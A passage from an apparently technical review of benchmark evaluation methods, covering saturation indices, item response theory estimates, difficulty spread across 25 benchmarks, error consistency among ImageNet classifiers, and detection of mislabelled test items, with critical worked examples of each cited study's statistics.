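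A substantial share of MMLU-Pro questions were very easy for the newer models. These models also had clearly higher overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro than the older models had on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro is meant to be the harder test. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of questions with low discrimination than MMLU, both overall and in most difficulty bands, as its builders had hoped. Some MMLU-Pro questions still discriminated poorly despite expert review.

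The easy questions are solid evidence about MMLU-Pro and models of that period. The comparison of discrimination is weaker evidence because old models took the old test, new models took the new one, and no model in the comparison took both. The paper warns that differences between the model pools could affect discrimination as well as difficulty.

In a test long enough for the total score to track ability closely, a two-parameter point with a = 1 and b = 0 has an item-rest correlation of about 0.41 if the pool's abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation is about 0.24. Every question therefore appears to discriminate better in a pool that mixes very weak and very strong models. The newer pool could have produced some of MMLU-Pro's advantage by being more varied. Running the newer models on the 567 MMLU questions would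 show whether it did.

### The spread of difficulty in 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues surveyed 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine, logic, instruction-following and tasks for software agents. For each benchmark, they reported the Wasserstein distance from a uniform distribution and the length of the largest empty interval, and flagged values of 0.10 or more.

Nine of the 25 are classification tasks in the sense used here, because the model picks one of a fixed list of options:

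| Classification benchmark | Test points | Distance from uniform | Largest empty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | **0.178** | 0.045 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | **0.157** | 0.042 |
| MMLU-Pro Biology | 717 | **0.125** | 0.045 |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 1,299 | **0.121** | 0.035 |
| MMLU-Pro Chemistry | 1,132 | **0.114** | 0.072 |
| BBH, 5 objects | 250 | 0.099 | **0.128** |
| BBH, 3 objects | 250 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
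| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| BBH, 7 objects | 250 | 0.077 | 0.059 |

Flagged values are in bold. Ten of the 25 benchmarks are far from uniform. Five of them are in the table, and the others are MATH-500, Minerva-Math, HumanEval, MBPP+ and IFEval. Eight have a large empty interval. Only one of these, a set of BBH logic puzzles, is a classification task. The other seven are HumanEval, four sets of competition mathematics problems (AMC23 and three years of AIME) and two agent benchmarks (CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench-Mini). HumanEval is the only benchmark with both problems.

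A large distance doesn't show whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard. If the density of points falls linearly from the easy end of the scale to zero at the hard end, three quarters of the points lie in the easier half, and the distance is 0.167. The mirror image, with most points in the harder half, gives the same distance. Spreading all the points evenly over the middle half of the scale gives 0.125, which is also the value for MMLU-Pro Biology. Strong models would get very different results on these three benchmarks.

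Benchmark size also affects both numbers. The easiest and hardest points set the ends of the rescaled axis, and these points are more extreme in a large benchmark, which squeezes the rest towards the middle. If difficulties follow a normal distribution, the distance from uniform is about 0.13 for 1,000 points but only about 0.06 for 30. Normally distributed difficulties would therefore be flagged on a large benchmark but not on a small one. All ten flagged benchmarks have at least 164 points, while the six smallest in the survey have 30 to 50 each.

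Small benchmarks can have large gaps in difficulty by chance. If 30 difficulties were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the largest gap between neighbours would average about 0.14 after rescaling. The three AIME sets, with 30 problems each, have largest gaps of 0.179, 0.158 and 0.119, which is about what chance would produce. Sun and colleagues correctly reply that a gap limits what a benchmark can detect regardless of its cause. They also point out that large gaps occur in larger benchmarks. The clearest case is the five-object BBH puzzles, which have a largest gap of 0.128, whereas 250 difficulties drawn at random from a uniform distribution would have a largest gap of only about 0.02.

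For classification benchmarks, the survey mostly found an uneven spread of test points and rarely found gaps. Whether the unevenness matters depends on the models being compared. On MedQA, a uniform spread would help little in comparing two strong models if the extra weight went to points that both already get right.

### A saturation index from top scores

Everything so far requires a response matrix. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation with only a benchmark's size n and the scores of its best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅:

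standard error = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues class saturation as high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The formula is unusual because it divides by √n, whereas the usual standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues use an effective size of n raised to a power, which they set to 0.5, so 10,000 test points count as 100. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90% on 10,000 points. With an effective size of 100, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which is high saturation. With the full 10,000 points, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, R is 4.9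 and the index is practically zero, so the choice of power determines whether this benchmark is rated as saturated.

A gap of 200 questions out of 10,000 is very unlikely to be due to chance by the ordinary calculation. The evidence is stronger than this, because the calculation treats the models' scores as independent even though they answered the same questions.

Akhtar and colleagues defend taking the square root of the test size by arguing that their benchmarks range from a few dozen points to several hundred thousand, and that full sizes would make the large ones look artificially unsaturated. But a large test does measure small differences more precisely. A better argument is that some noise, such as differences in prompts between the groups that report scores, doesn't shrink as a test grows. That would justify adding a fixed allowance to the standard error, but not taking the square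 root, which makes the allowance vary for reasons unrelated to prompts.

The paper works through five benchmarks, and the full-size index for each follows from its published R:

| Benchmark | Test points | Gap between first and fifth (percentage points) | Index with the discount | Index without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
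| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

The five benchmarks rank in the same order in both columns, and across all 60 benchmarks the two versions of the index have a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The labels are much less stable, with only 11 of the 60 benchmarks staying in the same band, out of the paper's five, when the discount is removed. The index can therefore be used to rank benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster, but the headline claim that nearly half of them are saturated depends on the choice of exponent.

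The bands also conflict with the paper's own test of statistical similarity, which treats the top models as alike if R is at most 1.96, equivalent to any index above 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, has an R of 1.23 with the discount, so its top five models count as alike. Yet the paper describes the benchmark as having low saturation and discriminating strongly. Without the discount, R is 8.7, which supports the paper's description of the benchmark but not its formula.

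Errors in the inputs can also change the index. Akhtar and colleagues list GPQA Diamond with 564 test points, but Zhou and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both count 198. The benchmark's top five scores range from 82.9% to 87.7%. With the discount, the index changes little, from 0.80 for 564 points to 0.88 for 198. Without the discount, it is 0.006 for 564 points and 0.16 for 198.

The paper found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 closed-ended benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, and 31 open-ended ones, so there is no sign that classification benchmarks saturate faster because of their format. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger test sets had lower saturation, but the formula makes this likely, because for the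 same two scores a larger n always gives a lower index, even with the discount.

### A screen with 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a simpler rule. They removed every benchmark on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. They did this before studying whether benchmarks with the same stated purpose rank models alike, for which they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, with up to 1,000 points from each.

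Only four benchmarks failed. Two of them, BoolQ and IMDB, are classic classification tasks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in IMDB a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The other two, DecodingTrust Stereotype and CIVICS, concern stereotypes and social values. Desai and colleagues stopped running four other benchmarks early because they already looked saturated. Counting those as failures would bring the total to eight out of 60.

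Desai and colleagues also dropped saturated parts of benchmarks that they otherwise kept. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions and questions whose passage gives the answer. For gender and race, they used only the ambiguous questions because accuracy on the others no longer separated the models. Averaging over both kinds would have shrunk the differences between models, just as trivial points do.

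Eight out of 60 is far fewer than the 29 out of 60 that Akhtar and colleagues found, mainly because the two rules compare different models. The median of 53 models is the 27th, so a benchmark could pass the median rule with the top 26 models tied, as long as the 27th was 5 points behind. The rule catches benchmarks that are useless for comparing almost any models, but it doesn't test whether a benchmark can separate the top five.

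Desai and colleagues also found test points that looked impossible for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, their prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as a route that goes west and then north. Any model that followed the instruction got these questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models got none of them right. In a response matrix, these points would look like the hardest in the benchmark. Desai and colleagues excluded bAbI and three other benchmarks with similar formatting problems. All four ask for free text, and the multiple-choice benchmarks did not show the problem.

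### Comparing audits that used different pools

Individual benchmarks fare differently from audit to audit. MMLU and HellaSwag are among the three easiest benchmarks in Zhou and colleagues' audit, yet both pass Desai and colleagues' screen. GPQA Diamond has the most headroom in one audit and neither of the faults that Sun and colleagues looked for, but it has high saturation by the default index. These results are compatible. Desai and colleagues' open models alone range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and MMLU can separate models across that range while doing little to separate the best ones.

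The differences make it risky to infer a trend from successive audits. If a benchmark looks easy in a 2025 audit and discriminating in a 2026 audit, the cause could be the models, the rule or the selection of points. Comparing the estimated difficulties doesn't settle which, because each audit has its own scale. Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark separately, so even within their audit a difficulty of 0.5 on MedQA has no fixed relation to 0.5 on ScienceQA.

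A shared set of models would link the scales only if the models were the same. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large evaluation project. On EntityMatching, a multiple-choice task, Llama-2-7B scored 85.1% in HELM and 17.6% in their run. HELM had tested the base version of the model with worked examples in the prompt, while Desai and colleagues tested the chat-tuned version without examples. Anyone who linked the two sets of results by the model's name would conclude that the questions had become much harder, although they had not changed.

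## Experiments with image classifiers trained in controlled ways

Audits of released models can't show why two models agree on so many test points, because the models usually differ in many ways at once. Meding and colleagues changed one factor at a time in their thirteen ImageNet networks, so they could have traced a large difference between two networks' answers to a specific cause. They varied the architecture, the random initial weights, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network during training) and the order of the training images.

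No factor made a large difference. As the first section reported, 48.2% of the 50,000 validation images were classified correctly by all thirteen networks, and 14.3% were misclassified by all thirteen. Meding and colleagues then tried eleven very different models, including some trained without labels and some with the transformer architecture that language models use. For this pool, they called an image trivial if at most one model got it wrong and impossible if at most one got it right. By these looser definitions, 46.0% of the images were trivial, 11.5% were impossible and 42.5% were contested. Allowing an exception raises the trivial and impossible shares, so the similar figures don't mean that the two pools agreed equally often.

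Meding and colleagues compared the shares with a binomial baseline, which assumes that the networks make independent errors, as in the first section's calculation. Under this baseline, if thirteen networks each had a 69% chance of being right on any image, between six and twelve would be right on about 97% of the images, and all thirteen would be wrong on about one image in four million. The real networks were all wrong on about 7,150 of 50,000 images.

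The looser definitions need their own baseline. If eleven coins each had an accuracy of 75% (an illustrative figure), at least ten would be right on about 20% of the images. That is still far below 46.0%, but the gap is much smaller than the strict baseline suggests. The baseline is also easy to reject, because it assumes every image is equally hard. Rejecting it shows that some images are harder than others for all the networks, but not that images fall into two separate groups with little in between.

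### Error consistency

To measure how often two classifiers succeed and fail on the same images, Meding and colleagues used error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, had introduced for comparing neural networks with people. It adapts Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. The observed agreement is the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. For classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

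expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The value of κ is 0 if the classifiers agree as often as independent ones would, negative if they agree less often, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images.

Meding and colleagues found κ values near 0.7. For two networks with 69% accuracy, the expected agreement is 57.2%, so a κ of 0.7 means that they agree on 87.2% of the images and disagree on about 6,400. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if two classifiers have equal accuracy, κ is the share of answers, here 70%, that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement.

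This reading fails when the accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high κ can go. For the weakest and strongest of the thirteen networks, at 65.87% and 71.47%, the highest possible value is 0.87. If one classifier is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. Klein and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier studies, also found that many published differences in κ between vision models were not statistically significant. Those comparisons used people's answers to a few hundred images per condition, and sampling noise is much smaller with 50,000 images.

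In an earlier study, Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen ImageNet-trained networks on altered images such as silhouettes and line drawings. Agreement was high among the networks, and higher than among people. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments. The networks may agree with one another because they all learned much the same strategy. Meding and colleagues proposed that the test images also contribute, because images that are trivial or impossible for every network raise κ regardless of how the networks do on the other images.

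### Removing the images on which all models agree

To test this, Meding and colleagues dropped the trivial and impossible images and measured error consistency again, and it fell towards zero. They concluded that pronounced differences between models become visible only after these images are removed.

Part of this fall is guaranteed. With only two classifiers, dropping every image that both get right or both get wrong leaves nothing but disagreements, so κ takes the lowest value that the remaining accuracies allow. The example of classifiers A and B from the section on mathematics shows both stages. Their pool agreed on 900 of 1,000 test points, and A and B disagreed on 55 of the other 100:

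| Points kept | Agreement between A and B | κ |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 94.5% | 0.78 |
| 100 contested | 45.0% | −0.08 |
| 55 discordant | 0.0% | −0.86 |

Nothing about A or B changes from row to row, and McNemar's statistic stays at 4.09 throughout.

The fall in κ follows largely from numbers known beforehand, even though the experiment used up to thirteen models. With more than two models, an image stays in the set whenever the pool is not unanimous, so any two networks could still agree on most of the remaining images. But if two of the thirteen networks each have the average accuracy of 69% and a κ of 0.7 with each other, they must agree on the 62.5% of images that the whole pool agrees on, and removing those images leaves a κ of 0.31 on the rest. A pair that started at 0.57 would end at zero.

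κ can also fall in this way when the images don't divide naturally into two groups. Suppose every classifier has the same chance of classifying a given image correctly, and this chance is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across images. Two such classifiers have a κ of 0.33. If an analyst tests eleven of them and drops the images that are trivial or impossible by the looser definitions, κ among the eleven falls to 0.09.

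Choosing the images with one set of networks and measuring κ on another would remove the guaranteed part of the fall in κ. In the same example, two new classifiers not used in the selection would have a κ of 0.19 on the remaining images. The further drop from 0.19 to 0.09, about 40% of the original fall, comes from measuring agreement on the same answers that decided which images to drop. The rest of the fall is real, but any filter that narrows the range of difficulty would also lower κ.

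With real networks, the held-out value, unlike the published one, would show whether networks tend to find the same contested images difficult. If it were close to zero, success on a contested image would depend mostly on chance differences in training. If it stayed well above zero, the networks would share a finer ordering of difficulty than the split into trivial, impossible and contested images shows.

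Low error consistency on the contested images also doesn't imply high discrimination. Two networks can fail on quite different images and still have the same accuracy because their disagreements cancel. The experiment shows that trivial and impossible images hide differences in *which* images models get right. Such images only shrink differences in how many images models get right, which remain visible in the accuracy scores.

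### What people find difficult

Meding and colleagues also asked people to predict which images are trivial and which are impossible for networks, and people were right 81.4% of the time. A person can therefore roughly sort candidate test images before anyone runs a pool of classifiers on them. But people judged only these two extremes, and the images in between, which classifiers disagree on and which decide rankings, are presumably harder to sort.

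Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured an image's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, the shortest duration at which most viewers identify the object correctly. Viewers saw an image for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that stops further visual processing, and then picked the object from a list of 50. The experiment collected 200,382 answers about 4,771 images from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a set of household photographs taken to avoid the usual backgrounds and angles. Seven people saw each image at each of six durations.

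People easily recognised most images in both sets, and these images account for slightly under 90% of a model's score. Most models did much worse on the images that people needed longer to recognise. In a smaller laboratory version, people given ten seconds were nearly always right, so the hard images were mostly recognisable and correctly labelled. They are therefore better candidates for a harder benchmark than images that every network gets wrong, some of which may have no right answer.

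The size of the skew is partly due to the design. Mayo and colleagues cropped each image around its object, which removes the clutter that makes many photographs hard, and chose 50 household objects that look different from one another. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog, which a viewer may see clearly but be unable to name.

Viewing time is also an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model. ImageNet and ObjectNet had nearly the same distribution of viewing times, but models do much worse on ObjectNet. Mayo and colleagues tried to predict whether an image's viewing time was short, medium or long from three measurements taken inside a network, including how early in training it learned the image. The predictions were right 47.7% of the time. With three possible answers, that is a much weaker result than their description of the measurements as accounting for about half the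 variance in difficulty.

Human measures of difficulty have the advantage of not changing when models improve. The proportion of a pool of 2021 networks that classify an image correctly will become outdated as those networks do, but an image that took people 150 milliseconds to recognise in 2023 should still take about that long.

### Does the order of models survive on new images?

If trivial and impossible images distorted the ImageNet ranking badly, a new test set with a different mix of difficulty should produce a different ranking. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, provide the main evidence that this doesn't happen. They collected 10,000 new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same photo site, similar upload dates and the same instructions to the paid workers who checked the labels. Every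 model they tested lost accuracy, and the drops ranged from 11 to 14 percentage points. The order hardly changed:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
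| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The models that move most are at the top of the table, where the original scores were 0.4 points apart and the new ones are equal after rounding. The preserved order is therefore strong evidence about models several points apart but weak evidence about the leaders.

Recht and colleagues traced the drop to the difficulty of the images. They built three versions of the new test set from the same candidates, which differed only in how often the workers had agreed that an image showed its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the version that best matched the original's rate of agreement, 3.2 points below on a stricter one, and 2.1 points above on the version with the highest agreement. The 14-point difference between the first and last versions is as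 large as the accuracy range of the neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and some equally weak models. On all three versions, the relationship between the models' new and original scores was still nearly linear.

They offer a simple model of how this could happen, which closely resembles the Rasch model. Each network j has a skill sⱼ, each image has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(sⱼ − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like the logistic one. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

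Φ((sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Changing μ or σ changes every network's score, but a more skilled network always scores higher than a less skilled one. Recht and colleagues say that the model should not be taken as the true explanation. Still, the model shows that we should expect networks to keep their order when their success curves don't cross, as the theory of difficulty distributions also implied.

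The accuracy gaps between models did change. On ImageNet, a gap of one percentage point on the old test set became about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes where the best models already scored above 95%, it became about 1.7 points. The best CIFAR-10 model led the sixth-best by 1.3 points on the old test set and by 2.5 on the new one. The old CIFAR-10 test set made the gaps between strong models look much smaller, as one would expect when most of its images are trivial for them.

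A wider gap between two models' scores makes them easier to tell apart only if the noise doesn't grow in proportion. By the unpaired calculation, two ImageNet models at 80% and 82% are 8.1 standard errors apart on 50,000 images. Their predicted scores on the new test set, 68.6% and 70.8%, would be 7.6 standard errors apart on the same number of images, so the harder images give no advantage. For the two CIFAR-10 models, the gap rises from 6.2 to 7.6 standard errors if both test sets have 10,000 images. Harder test points help most when accuracy is near 100%.

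Researchers had worried that years of tuning models against the same test images would make the scores meaningless. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) prove that similar models overfit a shared test set less, because a lucky set of images raises all their scores together. They also studied 66 ImageNet models and found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% expected by chance (a κ of about 0.6).

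Similarity between models also makes paired comparisons more precise. If two equally accurate models disagree on 15% of 50,000 images, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is 0.17 percentage points. If they disagreed on 38%, as they would if their errors were independent, it would be 0.28 points. A large benchmark can therefore reveal fairly small differences even when models agree on most images.

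### ImageNet in 2026

ImageNet's annual contest ended in 2017. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's top-5 error (how often the right class is missing from a model's five best guesses) had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25%. Researchers still report ordinary accuracy on the validation images, but the record has barely moved since 2022. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* lists the top three scores as 91.0%, 90.98% and 90.94%, all from the spring of 2022. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), a leaderboard updated in May 2026, also lists 91.0% in first place.

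The gap of 0.06 points between first and third is about 30 images. McNemar's test would find it significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 235 of the 50,000 images, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. Label errors limit the top scores further. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. Peychev, Müller and colleagues report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that leading models already exceed 95% with corrected sets of labels.

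Newer models change the share of trivial images, partly because they are more accurate. The three leaders each get about 9% of the images wrong, so all three are right on at least 72.9% of the images, even if their errors never overlap. A pool that includes the leader can have at most 9% impossible images, compared with 14.3% for the thirteen networks. Meding and colleagues acknowledge that the shares they report apply to the models they studied and would change with more accurate ones.

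But the trivial share also depends on which older or weaker models are in the pool. The 66 models that Mania and colleagues studied were more accurate on average than the thirteen networks, yet all 66 were right on only 27.8% of the images, because the pool included AlexNet and similar models. At least 60 of the 66 were right on 55.9%. A few weak models, or even one, may therefore be enough to make the trivial share low.

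Weak image classifiers have reappeared among general-purpose models. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 625 of the ImageNet classes. With the original labels, EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, scored 90.13%. GPT-4o, a chatbot model that also accepts images, scored 76.40%, and PaliGemma 2, a smaller model of the same general kind, scored 37.11%. In a pool of all thirteen models, at most 37.11% of the images can be trivial, meaning that every model classifies them correctly. EVA-02 and the second-best model, which scored 88.17%, must both be right on at least 78.3%.

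## Testing whether the estimates can be trusted

The share of trivial images on ImageNet depends heavily on which classifiers are in the pool, and so do estimates for single test points. When most of a pool misses a point, the point may be hard, its label may be wrong, or the classifiers may share a weakness. Proportion correct is low in all three cases. Discrimination can sometimes distinguish them, but it is much harder to estimate.

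### What a wrong label does

Researchers can study wrong labels by adding them to a dataset on purpose. In 2016 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues added 10% random noise to Cassini, an artificial dataset of 200 points in three classes, to find out whether the points that even the best classifiers miss are difficult or just noise.

The logistic formulas show how the two should differ. Take an easy point from a two-class problem, with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = −2. Swapping its label turns every right answer into a wrong one and the reverse, so the chance of success changes from P to 1 − P. Since 1 − σ(a(θ − b)) equals σ(−a(θ − b)), the swap reverses the sign of a and leaves b where it was. With three classes, a classifier that misses the true class may pick either of the other two, so its chance of matching the wrong label is about half as large. The last column of the table shows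 a truly hard point with a = 1 and b = 2:

| Ability θ | Easy point, right label | Same point, wrong label, two classes | Same point, wrong label, three classes | Hard point, right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 27% | 13% | 5% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 1% | 50% |

A classifier of average ability has a 12% chance of success on both the mislabelled two-class point and the hard point. As ability increases, the chance of success falls on the mislabelled point and rises on the hard one.

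The difficulty estimate for the mislabelled point can be badly misleading, and it depends on whether the software allows negative discrimination. If negative values are allowed, the fit gives the point a difficulty of −2, which marks it as easy although hardly any classifier gets it right. If the discrimination *a* must be positive, the fitted curve is nearly flat. With *a* = 0.1, the difficulty must be about 20 to give the average classifier a 12% chance of getting the point right, which marks it as extremely hard.

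Random label errors are the easiest to detect, because they have no pattern for a classifier to learn. Annotators' real mistakes often follow a pattern, such as confusing two similar breeds of dog, and a classifier trained on labels from the same source can learn it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers confirmed that about half were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets, and at least 6% for ImageNet's validation images.

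After the labels were corrected, ResNet-50 still outperformed the smaller ResNet-18 at the actual prevalence of originally mislabelled images, but ResNet-18 would have led if that prevalence had risen by 6%. The larger network was better at reproducing the annotators' mistakes along with their correct labels. On mislabelled images, the stronger model is therefore more likely to match the wrong label, so a test point can have positive discrimination even when its label is wrong.

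### Finding wrong labels in language benchmarks

Land and Bikel used their four-parameter fits to rank test points by how likely the answer key was to be wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious points, 95% were mislabelled. Of all the points the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it did not flag. The ranking also beat a classifier trained specifically to find label errors. This is good evidence that item response theory can direct human reviewers to the points whose labels need checking.

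Fixing the flagged points is limited evidence that a benchmark is clean. If 3% of the 19,164 points that Land and Bikel fitted were flawed, that would be about 575 points, nearly three times the top 200. The "subjective" category also includes questions with more than one defensible answer, which an editor can't fix by changing the answer key.

Mislabelled points can also help detect contamination. A model that has learned a subject is unlikely to reproduce a one-off mistake in the answer key, so a model that agrees with many wrong keys may have seen the benchmark in training. Land and Bikel found anomalies of this kind, but these could also come from tuning a model too closely to a benchmark, or from a source that contains the same mistakes, since benchmark builders often copy earlier benchmarks along with their errors.

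The hardest questions are a natural place to look for wrong keys. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the researchers grouped questions by proportion correct and averaged the item-rest correlations in each group:

| Proportion correct | MMLU questions | Average item-rest correlation | MMLU-Pro questions | Average item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
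| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

A quarter of the MMLU questions are in the hardest group, and on average they don't separate strong models from weak ones at all. This can't be mainly because item-rest correlations tend to shrink when nearly all models fail or nearly all succeed, since the easiest MMLU-Pro questions still have an average correlation of 0.50.

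Guessing among four options would give 25% correct, so on questions below 20% the models must have favoured an option marked wrong or given answers that the scoring program rejected. Either a cleverly misleading question or an error in the answer key would lead them to an option marked wrong. Someone can tell which by reading the 144 questions, but not from the statistics. The older models that answered MMLU may also have been too weak for these questions, in which case stronger models would now get them right and the correlations would rise.

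### Changing the pool

The same researchers tested how much their MMLU-Pro estimates depended on the choice of models. They enlarged the pool from 72 models to 122 and drew 72 at random, with replacement, 1,000 times. Across the 1,000 questions, the correlation between the estimates from these draws and the original estimates averaged 0.99 for proportion correct and 0.97 for item-rest correlation. They then left out one developer's models at a time. Removing OpenAI's 21 models had the largest effect, but the correlations with the full pool stayed above 0.98.

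These figures are less reassuring than they look. The original 72 models are among the 122, and leaving out any one developer keeps at least 95 of the 122, so the estimates being compared share most of their data and will agree. A high correlation across questions is also compatible with large errors on single questions. The standard error of one question's item-rest correlation averaged 0.07, so a question with an estimate of 0.10 may well have a true value of zero.

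A stricter test is to compare two pools of models with no members in common. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran 102 language models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematical word problems in eleven languages. For each language they repeatedly split the models into two halves of 51 and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. The two rankings of the problems by discrimination had an average Spearman correlation of 0.61, ranging from 0.42 to 0.75. Dhar and colleagues call this strong agreement. The correlation is high enough to show that the estimates aren't pure noise, but it is far below 0.97. Part of the gap may be due to the different benchmark, the different measure of discrimination and the smaller pools.

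Both tests draw their pools from one population of models. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, instead ran three quite different pools on the same questions. The pools were six models from the Qwen3 family, six from the older Qwen2.5 family, and a mixture of six Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. Hu and colleagues ordered each pool by accuracy on the benchmark and collected 20 answers from every model to every question. They flagged a question if stronger models did worse on it by more than chance would explain. The table gives the share of questions they flagged on four of their six benchmarks:

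| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

The share of GSM8K questions flagged is seven times as high with the mixed pool as with Qwen2.5, although the questions and the answer key are the same. The rule is meant to flag at most 5% of sound questions, so a benchmark with no faulty questions could produce the 3.8% flagged with Qwen2.5. A reviewer who relied on the mixed pool would have sent more than a quarter of GSM8K back for checking.

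Wrong answer keys can't explain the GPQA figures either, because Grok 4's high score on the benchmark's Diamond subset means the key can contain few errors, unless the model reproduces them. Hu and colleagues note that a flag can come from a defective question, a scoring fault or a model that is unusually good at one kind of problem. The 20 repeated answers make this last cause easier to see, because they measure each model's success rate precisely enough to reveal small quirks, but they don't make the six models more representative of models in general.

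Hu and colleagues found real faults when they examined flagged questions, including duplicate options, wrong reference answers and an error in their own program for extracting the MATH answers. They present one case from each benchmark, which is too few to estimate how many flags point to real faults.

### Changing the other test points

Zhou and colleagues kept the pool fixed and changed the test points. They trained their neural version of the four-parameter model on random subsets of the 41,871 points and compared each point's parameters with those from the full fit:

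| Share of points in the subset | Difficulty | Discrimination | Guessing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The entries are Pearson correlations, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as evidence of stability, but the test is easy to pass. Even the smallest subset has more than 12,000 points, enough to estimate the abilities of twelve models very precisely, and each point keeps the same twelve models' answers. With almost the same abilities and identical answers, a stable method should return almost the same parameters.

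Larger subsets share more data with the full fit and should agree with it better, but the correlation for discrimination falls from 0.82 to 0.74 as the subset grows, and the correlation for difficulty dips in the middle. Much of the variation probably comes from the fitting procedure, such as the networks' random starting weights, because twelve answers are too few to estimate four parameters precisely. The experiment also doesn't test how the choice of pool affects the estimates, since all the fits use the same models.

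### Why the best-looking points disappoint

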